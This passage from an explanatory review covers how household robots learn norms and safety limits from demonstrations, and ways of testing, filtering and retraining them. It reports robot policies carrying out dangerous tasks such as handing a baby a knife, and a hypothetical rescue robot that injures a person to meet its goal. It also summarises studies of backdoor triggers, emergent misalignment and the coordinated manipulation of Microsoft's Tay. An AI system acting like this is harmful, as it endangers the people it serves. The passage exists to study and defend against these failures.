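Suppose that, from the images alone, the model would move the hand 10 centimetres left, towards the knife block, and that adding the instruction "put the knife in the drawer" reduces this to 4. With $\omega = 2$, the movement becomes $10 + 2 \times (4 - 10) = -2$, so the hand moves 2 centimetres right, towards the drawer. The best version raised π0.5's success on new tasks to 21.7 percent and reduced how often it did the old task to 36.2 percent. On physical robots, success rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points. *CofactVLA* (2026), which also corrects for what a model would do without the instruction, reports a gain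 of 52.3 points on physical robots in unfamiliar conditions. The problem seems treatable, though π0.5 still did the old task more often than the new one.

Teachers can also tell the robot what they are paying attention to. In *CIVIL* (2025), by Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, a person teaches a robot arm to make coffee, and during the lessons the cup always stands beside a bowl. Robots that used existing methods sometimes learned to go to the bowl, and failed once it was gone. With CIVIL, the teacher attaches markers to the objects that matter and describes the task aloud, and the robot learns to ignore the rest of the image. It doesn't need the markers after training. The researchers report that robots taught this way did better in new situations and that teaching took less time overall. But the method relies on teachers knowing which features guide them. The owner might mark the knife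 but forget to mention who or what receives it, because the difference between a child and a knife block seems too obvious to mention.

Causal confusion can also occur when a robot learns a reward function instead of copying actions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the confusion persisted even after people had compared many pairs of attempts.

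### Asking about norms in each new place

A robot can ask people directly which norms apply where it is. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tested this on Pepper, a humanoid robot, at Pennsylvania State University. They drove it to ten places: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each place, the robot did the following:

1. It turned its head for 20 seconds to film its surroundings.
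2. A neural network that had already learned from photographs of places turned the images into lists of numbers, and the software compared these with averages from earlier places. If nothing was close enough, the robot said that the place was new. Otherwise it named the type.
3. The experimenter typed the correct type, and the software updated its averages.
4. The robot asked up to three yes-or-no questions, chosen at random, about whether it was allowed to do one of six things there.
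5. It stored each answer as a Dempster–Shafer range for that action in that type of place.

Pepper was right about four of the five places that were new to it and four of the five whose type it already knew. Learning about a place took about a minute. The answers were as follows, with "mixed" where the two places of a type differed:

| Permitted? | Bathroom | Classroom | Library | Office | Kitchen |
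|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk loudly | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Talk quietly | yes | mixed | mixed | yes | mixed |
| Be quiet | yes | mixed | mixed | mixed | yes |
| Listen | yes | yes | not asked | yes | yes |
| Watch through its cameras | no | not asked | yes | not asked | yes |
| Walk | yes | not asked | not asked | yes | not asked |

Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, and these answers account for all 30. So whenever it asked the same question in two places of the same type, it got a different answer the second time. (The paper's text says that Pepper never asked about watching in libraries, so there may be one exception.) The type of room evidently didn't describe the context in enough detail. The system stored a "no" followed by a "yes" as a range of 0 to 0.5, but it stored other mixed answers as 0.5 to 1, presumably because the "yes" came first, though the order shouldn't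 matter.

The experiment shows that a robot can link norms to places it recognises, but not that it behaves better as a result, because Ayub and Wagner left to future work the step of having the robot act on the norms. Their system can represent actions as required or forbidden, but Pepper asked only about permission. The experimenter gave all the answers, which the researchers assumed were correct. In the household, "kitchen" would be the wrong context for a norm about knives, because the owner and the child are often there together.

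### Institutions as context

Some situations come with norms that people have already worked out, such as paying in a shop before leaving. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) gave a simulated robot this kind of knowledge as a description of an institution, which consists of roles, actions, objects and norms. In the shop institution, the buyer must take the goods, must pay at the place for paying, and must take the goods before paying. A separate list, the grounding, connects these terms to the scene, so that the buyer is the robot Robby, the goods are a battery, and the place for paying is a cash register.

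Software then turns the norms into rewards for reinforcement learning by classifying each norm as fulfilled, broken or neither as Robby acts. In the basic version, Robby gets 1 point once every norm is fulfilled. A later version adds two norms, for a total of five: Robby must leave by the door and must pay before leaving. It also gives Robby a fifth of a point for each fulfilled norm, until Robby breaks one. Robby then gets nearly 2 points for buying the battery, but only 0.2 for taking it and walking out without paying.

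With 3 items on sale, Robby learned to shop properly from the basic reward. With 13 items, it succeeded in only one of ten attempts when it received all 162 numbers describing the scene. Almost all attempts succeeded when the software described in detail only the objects named in the grounding, which took 39 numbers. The smaller description also let Robby reuse what it had learned. After the researchers changed "goods" from the battery to a drill, Robby bought the drill without retraining. They also applied the shop's norms to a factory yard, where a slower robot had to lift a box from a conveyor belt and leave it at a hatch. It managed this in most attempts, whereas a robot trained from scratch in the yard learned almost nothing in four million steps.

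The factory result also shows how much depends on the grounding. Nobody buys anything in the yard; leaving a box at the hatch takes the place of paying. The robot learned a sequence of actions without learning what a purchase is, so a wrong entry in the list could make it do harm while following every norm. In a kitchen institution, for example, the software could give the role of "cook" to the child instead of the owner. Tomic and colleagues wrote the norms by hand, tested them only in simulation and used one institution at a time. They point out that a real shopper follows several institutions at once, including general norms such as not bumping into people.

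### Norms that teachers leave unstated

People teaching a task rarely mention the norms around it. In *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, Scheutz gives the example of a robot told to build a fence. The robot needs wood, and the nearest wood may be the neighbour's fence. No one would think to tell a human builder not to take it. Likewise, a recipe for a Thanksgiving turkey assumes that the bird is already dead. Scheutz also lists the norm that, in the kitchen, a robot carrying a knife shouldn't point it at people as it moves towards them.

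Scheutz expects people to leave more out of their instructions when a robot seems human. If it speaks fluently or has a face, they tend to assume it knows other things a person would know, such as who owns what. A household robot that chats well about cooking could therefore get less complete instructions than one that only beeps.

A general norm such as "don't take other people's belongings" would cover the fence without mentioning fences, as long as the robot could identify the fence's owner. This is one advantage of teaching norms separately from tasks. A planner built on a large language model would probably have learned from its training text that people buy wood for fences. But the planners that Azeem and colleagues tested approved some harmful instructions stated outright, so it would be risky to rely on such planners to supply every restriction the teacher omits.

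### When to learn

A robot that learns from everything it sees will learn from things nobody meant as lessons. If the owner nudges its arm while reaching for the salt, the robot may take this as a correction. The robot could instead learn only in sessions that the owner starts and ends with a phrase such as "watch this". People would probably take more care during a session, and the robot would ignore the visitor's hurried handovers unless he started a session himself.

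But marked sessions are likely to make causal confusion worse. The owner would tend to teach at the same counter, in good light and with the child out of the room, so the features that matter most would rarely vary. Constant learning captures more varied situations but also more mistakes. As a compromise, the robot could observe all the time but change its policy only after asking someone whether an observation was a good example. Learning less from inexplicable corrections would also help, since it would let the robot ignore many accidental nudges.

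Verbal warnings cover acts that nobody should demonstrate or let the robot try. Behaviour cloning can't learn directly from a warning, because it only makes recorded actions more probable. Scheutz gives the example of a rescue robot that has to find wounded people in collapsed buildings. It finds someone unhurt and injures them so that it can report them as wounded. He argues that such cases are hard to prevent without explicitly telling the robot which actions it must not use to reach its goal. But someone has to foresee an act before they can warn against it. They also have to give the warning the right scope, because "Never point a blade at anything" would stop the robot from using the knife block.

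### When to ask

A robot that is unsure can ask for help. If it has a probability $p$ of being right, a mistake costs $L$ and a question costs $q$ in the person's time, then asking is worthwhile when

$$(1 - p)\,L > q$$

provided that the answer settles the matter. If a mistake with a knife costs 50 times as much as a question, a robot that is 90 percent sure should ask, because $0.1 \times 50 = 5$ is more than 1. A robot that is 99 percent sure should go ahead.

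A causally confused robot can be very sure and still be wrong. The rule "lead with the blade at the counter" was right in every recording, so a robot that has learned only this rule has no reason to doubt it when the child is there.

de Haan and colleagues deal with this by making the robot consider many explanations at once. If the robot observes $n$ features, there are $2^n$ possible sets of features that could have guided the teacher, or more than a million for 20 features. They train a single network to act on any of these sets by hiding features at random during training. The robot then looks for situations $X$ in which the resulting policies disagree most:

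$$D(X) = \mathbb{E}_G\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_G(X), \pi_{\text{mix}}(X)\big)\right]$$

$\pi_G$ is the policy that uses only the features in set $G$, and $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the average of these policies over all feature sets. The robot asks the expert what to do in situations where the policies $\pi_G$ differ from $\pi_{\text{mix}}$, and favours the feature sets that best predict the answers. In the kitchen, the policy based on the receiver and the policy based on the place choose the same action in every recording, but different actions when a child is at the counter. The robot would ask about that case, and a single answer could rule out the dangerous policy.

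The researchers report that this version needed far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method, in which an expert labels the situations a learner gets into. They tested it mainly on simulated control tasks and video games. Their other version asks no questions and instead tries out the candidate policies to see which earns the most reward, which would be an unsafe way to learn about knives. Neither version can help with a feature that the robot doesn't perceive, because no candidate policy can use it.

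### Labelling bad examples during training

Designers can also label the context of bad examples instead of removing them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Inoculation Prompting*. Before fine-tuning, they added a short instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then left it out when they tested the models.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When the training examples included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the instruction, the model later used Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers added the instruction to the Spanish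 half only, it reliably used French. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

The method also works against emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in models trained on three datasets, including one of insecure code. But those models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, even when the instruction was removed. By analogy, labelling the visitor's recordings as malicious might keep a robot from becoming careless in general, but the robot might still offer the blade. To prevent that, the label would probably have to describe the blade-first handover itself.

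A label can work even when designers don't know which examples are bad. The researchers mixed 6,000 insecure examples that contained a trigger phrase with 6,000 secure ones that didn't. An instruction that described the model as evil only when the request contained "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger, even though the instruction didn't identify the phrase. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

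The protection is incomplete. The models still gave misaligned answers in rare cases, and some later instructions, even "You write secure code", brought the behaviour back. Small changes in wording also mattered, and "malice" worked better than "evil". A separate paper from the same month, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found in a small test that the method could push a trait below its original level. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the added instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. This could weaken the protection, because earlier work found that instructions which produce the behaviour more strongly also protect better against it.

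All three papers tested language models, not robots. A VLA also takes written instructions, so designers could try the same thing by relabelling the visitor's recordings from "hand over the knife" to "hand over the knife carelessly, blade first". The robot could still learn from the recordings how to grasp and carry a knife. But the new label can confine the careless habit to that instruction only if the policy responds to instructions, and the VLAs that Fang and colleagues tested often didn't.

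## Checking and limiting what the robot has learned

Suppose the visitor's blade-first recordings pass every earlier check and the robot learns from them. Imitation learning has no built-in safety rule to correct this, and the robot may not even learn a rule that its teachers always followed. Huang and colleagues trained two VLAs on recordings of people steering a robot arm to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. An obstacle stood nearby but never in the way, and nobody hit it. When the researchers placed the obstacle in the arm's usual path, the arm hit it in all 80 runs.

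Designers therefore need to find out what the policy does before anyone relies on it, and to limit it from outside or retrain it where it is dangerous.

### Testing with safe and unsafe twins

A robot that fails to push a metal object into a power socket may have recognised the danger, or it may lack the skill. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these explanations by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs much the same movements. In one pair the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a hob, and in another it hands a baby a toy or a knife. If the robot can do the harmless task but doesn't do the dangerous one, lack of skill is a poor explanation.

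HazardArena has 51 risky scenarios in seven categories, including fire, chemicals and privacy. For the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 harmless demonstrations and tested them in simulation on ten pairs of tasks, each with a harmless and a dangerous version. Early in training, the models rarely completed either version. As they got better at the harmless tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. By the end, the model π0 completed 36 percent of the harmless tasks and 33 percent of the dangerous ones.

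Completion rates understate the problem, because a robot can carry out nearly all of a dangerous task and then drop the object. The researchers also counted commitments, which are runs in which the robot reached a position where harm was imminent. π0 got that far in 61 percent of dangerous runs. Counting commitments can also change which model looks safer. At the power socket, the model NORA completed the dangerous task slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34 against 36 percent) but committed to it much more often (62 against 46 percent).

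The results on a physical arm were similar. Across five kinds of task, with 100 trials per instruction, π0 completed 46.0 percent of the harmless tasks and 39.6 percent of the dangerous ones. In handovers to a baby, represented by a soft dummy, it completed 89 percent of the harmless tasks and 82 percent of the dangerous ones.

In every demonstration used to fine-tune these models, the robot carried out the instruction, so the fine-tuning included no examples of refusing. The experiment shows that their earlier training on web data didn't make up for this.

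### Recognising danger and acting on it

The web data may have taught the models about danger without affecting how they move. Chen and colleagues tested a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge that could make the robot hold still. Given the camera image and the instruction, the judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93 percent of the dangers to people. It caught none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a ring, and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category.

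The judge seems to have relied mainly on the instruction's wording, since it caught 92 percent of hazards from the text alone but only 24 percent from the image alone. In the kitchen, such a judge might flag "give the baby the knife" but not "hand over the knife", even if the robot was about to offer the blade first.

Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, looked for signs of recognition inside the VLAs themselves. They showed three models, VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA, 1,506 videos in which a robot causes harm at home, for instance by starting a fire or stabbing someone. Every frame came with the same instruction, "complete the household task". The researchers measured how unusual the changes in each model's internal activity were, compared with changes during the calm part of the videos. They also took the model's first predicted movement at the moment of harm and at the end of the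 video, and calculated

$$R = \frac{\text{distance to danger before} - \text{distance to danger after}}{\text{distance moved}}$$

If the gripper moves 5 centimetres and ends up 4 centimetres closer to the danger, $R$ is 0.8. The researchers counted values above 0.5 as heading straight for the danger and values below −0.5 as moving away.

Activity in the parts of the models that process images and language became more unusual around the moment of harm, while the part that generates movements reacted less. The models' first movements were mostly towards the danger, except on one of the two sets of videos, where X-VLA moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often.

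Neither finding shows that the models recognised danger and ignored it. A falling mug also changes the image, and when the researchers controlled for movement and appearance, the difference in activity shrank to about a third of its original size. They also didn't measure which way the models moved in calm scenes. A gripper normally moves toward the objects it works with, which is often where the harm happens in these videos.

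HazardArena's result is firmer because its twin scenarios show how the same model behaves when the danger is absent. HazardArena suggests that training on movements suppresses or bypasses what a model has learned about safety. The weak reaction in the movement-generating parts fits that explanation, but it would also fit a model that never detected the danger.

### Robot constitutions

Designers can also write the limits down. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that an AI model receives along with each request. People can write one by hand, but Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had software at Google DeepMind derive the rules from dangerous situations:

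1. The software takes a frame from a video of everyday work in a home or office.
2. A vision-language model proposes a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change.
3. The vision-language model invents several contexts for the new picture and writes good, neutral and bad instructions for each.
4. It also writes rules against the bad instructions, and the software assembles a constitution from such rules.

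The contexts make the rules depend on the situation as well as the object. Picking up a chainsaw may be right when a robot is demolishing a wooden structure but wrong when it is clearing a dinner table. The researchers also generated situations from hospital injury reports, which cover accidents that few designers would think of.

To apply a constitution, a model reads it together with the image, the context and a proposed instruction, and decides whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example, the proposed instruction was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected it, cited the rule about fire hazards and proposed turning off the stove first. People can therefore see which rule blocked an action and change the rule if it is wrong.

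The ASIMOV benchmark, which the same team built from these situations, measures how often a model's verdicts agree with people's. People labelled only 1,140 of its almost three million instructions, all in the test set. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 percent agreement, more than human-written constitutions or no constitution. Automatically amending one generated constitution to add nuance to its rules raised agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. An amendment might exempt the knife block from a rule against pointing blades.

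Even in the best result, the model disagrees with people on one instruction in six. The overall rate doesn't show how many of those errors were missed dangers and how many were needless refusals. The constitution's length is also a trade-off, because a short one leaves more to the model's own judgement and works only if that judgement is good. The researchers found that a long, prescriptive one held up better when the underlying model was compromised.

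These figures date from March 2025, and Google has since replaced its robot models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, for systems in which one model plans and calls on a VLA to carry out each step. It tests whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a person when it is unsure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims significant gains for the new planner in following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. Neither announcement gives scores, so the older models' 84.3 percent remains the most informative figure.

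A constitution could easily include a rule against pointing knives at people, which Sermanet and colleagues list among their examples of common-sense safety. But the checking model evaluates instructions, and "hand over the knife" breaks no rule. The policy doesn't determine which end of the knife points toward the person until the arm is moving. To apply the rule, the checking model would have to monitor the movement and react before the blade reached the person.

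Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together leave fewer gaps. If three safeguards each missed 10 percent of dangers independently, all three would miss only one danger in a thousand, but if they all missed the same dangers, three would be no better than one. A constitution and a vision-language judge could miss the same dangers if both depend on the wording of the instruction, so it makes sense to add a safeguard that works on the robot's movements.

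### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action that the policy proposes. If the action would break a limit, the filter substitutes the nearest one that doesn't. Engineers state the limit as a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. In a common design, called a control barrier function, the filter solves

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \|\tilde a - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x, \tilde a) + \alpha\, h(x) \ge 0$$

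where $a$ is the policy's action, $\dot h$ is how fast the safety margin would change and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The condition lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out.

For example, the limit could keep the tip of a knife at least 20 centimetres from anyone's body, so $h$ is the distance in centimetres minus 20. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, a tip 30 centimetres away may approach at up to 10 centimetres per second. At 22 centimetres it may approach at up to 2 centimetres per second, and at 20 it must stop. If the policy commanded an approach at 30 centimetres per second when the tip was 30 centimetres away, the filter would cut the speed to 10 centimetres per second.

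The robot never crosses the boundary, whatever its teachers did, as long as it starts in a safe state, can always carry out the corrected action and measures distances correctly. This is a much stronger assurance than a test or a written rule, but it covers only the limit that engineers put into $h$. A filter based on the distance between the arm and obstacles would allow the blade-first handover, because nothing collides.

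Overriding an action also has a drawback, because it can put the robot in a situation that no teacher recorded. In the knife example, the robot might stop with the blade 20 centimetres from the owner's hand. None of its recordings show a handover that stalls halfway, so its next action would be unpredictable. The filter would still prevent injury, but the robot might never hand over the knife.

The varied demonstrations that Huang and colleagues recommend reduced this drawback in their tests. Their filter used a camera to find the obstacle and kept the robot's hand from touching it. Each policy learned from the same 50 ordinary recordings of the task, plus 150 more that differed between policies. The table shows how often the arm completed the task without a collision for two VLAs, with 20 runs per figure.

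| Further recordings | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual path | no | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usual path | yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle | yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways round an obstacle | yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

None of the 240 filtered runs ended in a collision, but with ordinary recordings the filter often stopped the robot from finishing the task. Without the filter, π0.5 got the sponge into the basket in 30 percent of runs, hitting the obstacle each time. With the filter, it got the sponge there in only 5 percent.

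The variety of the recordings mattered more than their number. With 50 further recordings instead of 150, π0.5 still completed the sponge task safely in 50 to 60 percent of runs if the recordings were varied. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. After training on 100 recordings of ways round an obstacle in the sponge task and 100 ordinary drawer recordings, π0.5 closed the drawer safely 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent after training on ordinary recordings alone.

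The researchers prove that extra recordings improve coverage if they show situations closer to the ones the filter creates than the usual recordings do. Designers can't check this in advance, because those situations depend on the finished policy, the filter and the room, so they have to guess which detours the filter will force. For knives, useful recordings might show the owner starting a handover from unusual angles, or laying the knife down and turning it round.

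The robot still needs the filter even when its training recordings are varied. When the researchers switched the filter off, the policy trained on varied paths avoided the obstacle in 80 percent of runs, but in only 50 percent when the obstacle was unfamiliar. Surprisingly, the policy trained on paths around an obstacle did worse, at 65 and 35 percent.

### Stopping a learned behaviour

A filter blocks some of the effects of harmful behaviour but leaves the behaviour in the policy. Designers can instead retrain the policy to refuse. Chen and colleagues used software to generate examples in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, approaches the objects and then returns to its resting position. They mixed these with an equal number of harmless demonstrations. On the physical arm, the π0 policy completed 0.4 percent of dangerous tasks, down from 39.6 percent, while its success rate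 on harmless tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4 percent.

In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that look and sound alike, including the handovers to a baby. The researchers conclude that the model may learn the surface features of dangerous tasks rather than what makes them dangerous. The refusal examples also came from the same scenarios as the tests, so the result gives little evidence of how the model would handle hazards that nobody thought to include.

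A robot that refuses a prohibited task at the start may still be unable to stop once it has begun. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*. They let an unmodified VLA begin a prohibited task, then handed control to a version trained not to do it, either shortly after the gripper first closed or about halfway through the rest of the task. The table gives averages for three prohibited tasks: placing a bottle, placing some cream cheese and turning on a stove.

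| Training | Finishes when started from the beginning | Finishes after taking over | Drops or knocks something over after taking over | Success at permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.2% | 4.2% | 94.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.3% | 33.3% | 24.2% | 0% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0% | 32.9% | 16.7% | 98.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0% | 33.3% | 12.1% | 94.4% |
| SAFI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |

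Gradient ascent trains the policy to predict the prohibited actions badly, but it also ruined all the policy's other abilities. Negative preference optimisation is a gentler way to make those actions less likely, and here the researchers combined it with further training on permitted tasks. Refusal examples teach the robot to return to its resting position, as in HazardArena.

The policy trained on refusal examples never turned on the stove when it started the task from the beginning, but it did so in 97.5 percent of early takeovers and in all later ones. In its training examples for that task, the robot always turned back before touching the stove, so none showed it stopping after it had grasped the knob. In the bottle task it did stop, but it dropped the bottle in 65 percent of later takeovers. A test that counted only finished tasks would have recorded the runs with dropped bottles as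 safe.

The researchers' own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), teaches the robot what to do instead at every stage:

1. Designers check in simulation that simply holding still would be safe at the points where the policy might take over.
2. Software goes through demonstrations of the prohibited task and replaces each recorded action with $a_{\text{hold}}$, which keeps the arm still and repeats the current gripper command.
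3. The policy trains on these altered demonstrations and on unaltered ones of permitted tasks, minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prohibited}}\big|\pi_\theta(s) - a_{\text{hold}}\big| + \mathbb{E}_{\text{permitted}}\big|\pi_\theta(s) - a\big|$$

Both terms are necessary. In two other sets of tasks, a policy trained without the first term still completed almost every prohibited task, and a policy trained without the second failed every permitted task.

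A further comparison confirms that it matters which stages of a task the training examples cover. When the researchers taught the robot to hold still only in the moments before it first closed its gripper, it refused at the start of a task but finished at least 98.7 percent of tasks after taking over. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole task, it finished 0.6 percent after taking over. Across all three sets of tasks, SAFI cut completion after a takeover from 99.7 to 1.3 percent and lowered success at permitted tasks by at most 2.3 percentage points.

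SAFI's remaining failures came mostly from one task, in which the robot was carrying a bowl that had stood between a plate and a small dish. The robot finished 27.5 percent of the later takeovers in that task, and in a longer test its grip on the bowl tended to slip. The researchers tested SAFI only in simulation, with one VLA, a single training run, and tasks where holding still was safe. The method also stopped a planted backdoor, but it needed the poisoned recordings, which designers can't supply if they haven't discovered the attack.

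A policy that refuses from the beginning may never reach the middle of the task by itself. In a home, the robot could still face a refusal partway through, for example if the child walks in after it has picked up the knife. To prepare for that, designers would need demonstrations in which the child appears at different stages. They would also need a better fallback than freezing, because a robot that freezes while offering the blade leaves it pointing at the child. The researchers suggest teaching other responses in future, such as putting an object down or withdrawing.

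### Learning limits from careful people

Filters and fallbacks need someone to decide what is too close or too dangerous, and no engineer could list every pair of objects in a kitchen. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, a different team from HazardArena's, learn these limits from videos of people handling things carefully. For two objects of types $\phi$ at a distance $d$, they calculate a score called viability:

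$$v(d, \phi) = P(\text{distance} < d \mid \text{safe}, \phi)\; P(\text{safe} \mid \phi)$$

The first factor is the share of the time that careful people bring the two objects closer than $d$. It comes from seven videos, each up to two minutes long, of a person moving one object around another on a table. A small network extends the pattern to similar objects. The second factor is a general estimate of how safely the two objects go together, based on ChatGPT's ratings of about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 to 5. The researchers make this estimate less strict as the distance grows. Risk is high where viability is low. In one experiment, the robot's route planner stayed far enough from each object for viability to reach 0.1.

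The first factor is useful because no one has to demonstrate anything dangerous. If people carry a cup of water in a wide arc around a laptop, their detour is evidence that carrying water over the laptop is unsafe. The second factor covers objects that don't appear in the videos.

In 16 tests on a robot arm, 14 people rated how risky the movements looked. Routes planned with the learned risks received one of the two best ratings 88 percent of the time, about as often as routes steered by a person (85 percent). A vision-language-action model (VLA) and a diffusion policy that had learned directly from about 30 careful demonstrations received such ratings 13 to 14 percent of the time. Part of that gap may come from the planner, which keeps its distance by design. Still, the result suggests a few careful demonstrations can be more useful for setting limits than for teaching whole movements.

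The method considers the distance between things but not their orientation, so it couldn't distinguish the handle of a knife from the blade in a handover. Its results also depend on the person in the videos. Suppose ChatGPT's rating gives a knife near a person a 0.2 chance of being safe, ignoring the adjustment for distance. If the owner brings the blade within 20 centimetres of people only 10 percent of the time, viability at that distance is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, and the robot stays further away. If the visitor records the videos instead and brings the blade that close 70 percent of the time, viability is 0.14, and the robot may do the same.

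## Why greater autonomy makes the problem harder

Nearly every safeguard so far depends on a person: a designer who picks the teachers, a reviewer who vets ten handovers, or an owner who explains what a correction meant. A robot that learns more by itself needs these people less, so they see less of what it learns.

### Learning after release

If a robot keeps learning at home, anyone there can become a teacher, and its policy gradually drifts from the one the designers tested.

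Microsoft had this problem in March 2016 with Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft promised on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Microsoft took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised and explained that his team had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the system, but a group of users had launched a coordinated attack on a weakness the team had overlooked.

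Lee didn't identify the weakness. Neowin reports that users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they wrote, so some of the worst messages were repeated on command rather than learned. The case is good evidence that tests before release can miss what hostile users will do, but weaker evidence about how quickly a machine picks up bad values.

Robot companies now gather data in ways that give them less control over who teaches their robots. 1X, a California company, took orders for its NEO humanoid and planned the first home deliveries for 2026. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes sessions that the owner schedules, in which a remote operator wearing a headset steers the robot through harder chores. These sessions also train NEO's neural network. In January 2026, 1X announced a version that draws on internet-scale video as well as robot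 data, and called it a major step towards robots that teach themselves.

Other companies record people instead of robots. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property owner with more than 100,000 homes, to collect training data for Figure's humanoids. Figure also says that its robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms using only first-person video of people. NVIDIA trained a VLA on over 20,000 hours of first-person video and found that its prediction error fell steadily as the amount of video multiplied, which gives companies a reason to collect much more.

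A company can at least train and supervise a remote operator, though the operator may not know that the child in this house mustn't have knives. People filmed at home may not be trying to teach anything. One reviewer would need ten years of full-time work to watch 20,000 hours of them, so software has to do most of the curation. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that matching human movements to a robot has required manual work, and reports that VLAs can learn from human video as their training broadens. If engineers no longer need to do this matching by hand, they will have one fewer occasion to look at the data.

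### Robots that choose their own sources

A robot could also search for teachers itself, as SGIM-ACTS did among three simulated teachers. It needs some measure of how good a teacher is, and the search will favour teachers who score better on that measure than they should.

Suppose the household robot rates sources by how quickly they get a knife to someone. People can be quick because they are skilled or because they are careless and don't bother to turn the knife round. Say that skill and carelessness vary independently, follow bell curves and add equally to the score. If the robot picks the highest scorer among $n$ sources, then on average

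$$\text{skill} = \text{carelessness} = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

in standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. With 3 sources, $m_n$ is 0.85 and the chosen teacher is 0.6 above average in both. With 1,000 sources, $m_n$ is 3.24 and the teacher is 2.3 above average in both, or around the 99th percentile for carelessness. The wider search finds a much more skilled teacher and a much more dangerous one. If the fault in the measure were only random noise, searching more widely would do no such harm.

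The robot's choices also limit what it can learn later. Once it stops watching the owner, it sees few handle-first handovers and has little chance to discover its mistake.

The same fault can arise when software produces the lessons. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), a software teacher generates demonstrations in simulation, and a VLA trains on those that pass an automatic success check. The VLA then practises with task success as its reward. If a check for handovers tested only whether the knife reached the other person's hand, a blade-first handover would pass at both stages without anyone watching it.

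### One lesson for every robot

Scheutz notes that if connected robots share what they learn, teaching a task to one may teach it to all of them. He imagines a person starting to explain a drill to a robot, which interrupts to say that it has just learned everything it needs from other robots. The person then can't judge who taught the robot, and may never get to say what the drill mustn't be used for.

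Suppose a company has 10,000 household robots that share what they learn. If each robot learns one new lesson a week, and one lesson in 100,000 is harmful, then together they learn 520,000 lessons a year, about five of which are harmful.

| Arrangement | Harmful lessons that get through in a year | Robots that learn each one | Chance that a given robot has learned none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, no review | 5.2 | 1 | 99.95% |
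| Sharing, no review | 5.2 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Sharing, review catches 95% | 0.26 | 10,000 | 77% |
| Sharing, review catches 99% | 0.05 | 10,000 | 95% |

Even if a review catches 99 percent of harmful lessons, each household is about 100 times as exposed to them as it would be without sharing. When $N$ robots share everything, sharing raises the risk to each household if the review misses more than one harmful lesson in $N$. For this company the limit is one in 10,000, and it gets stricter as the company sells more robots.

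Releasing each lesson to 100 robots first would limit the damage if someone notices the harm before the wider release. If a lesson caused a visible problem in 5 percent of homes during a trial week, the chance of at least one report would be $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99 percent. But a lesson that causes one injury in 10,000 handovers could easily pass the trial. Sharing also makes repairs faster, because the company can withdraw a lesson from every robot at once.

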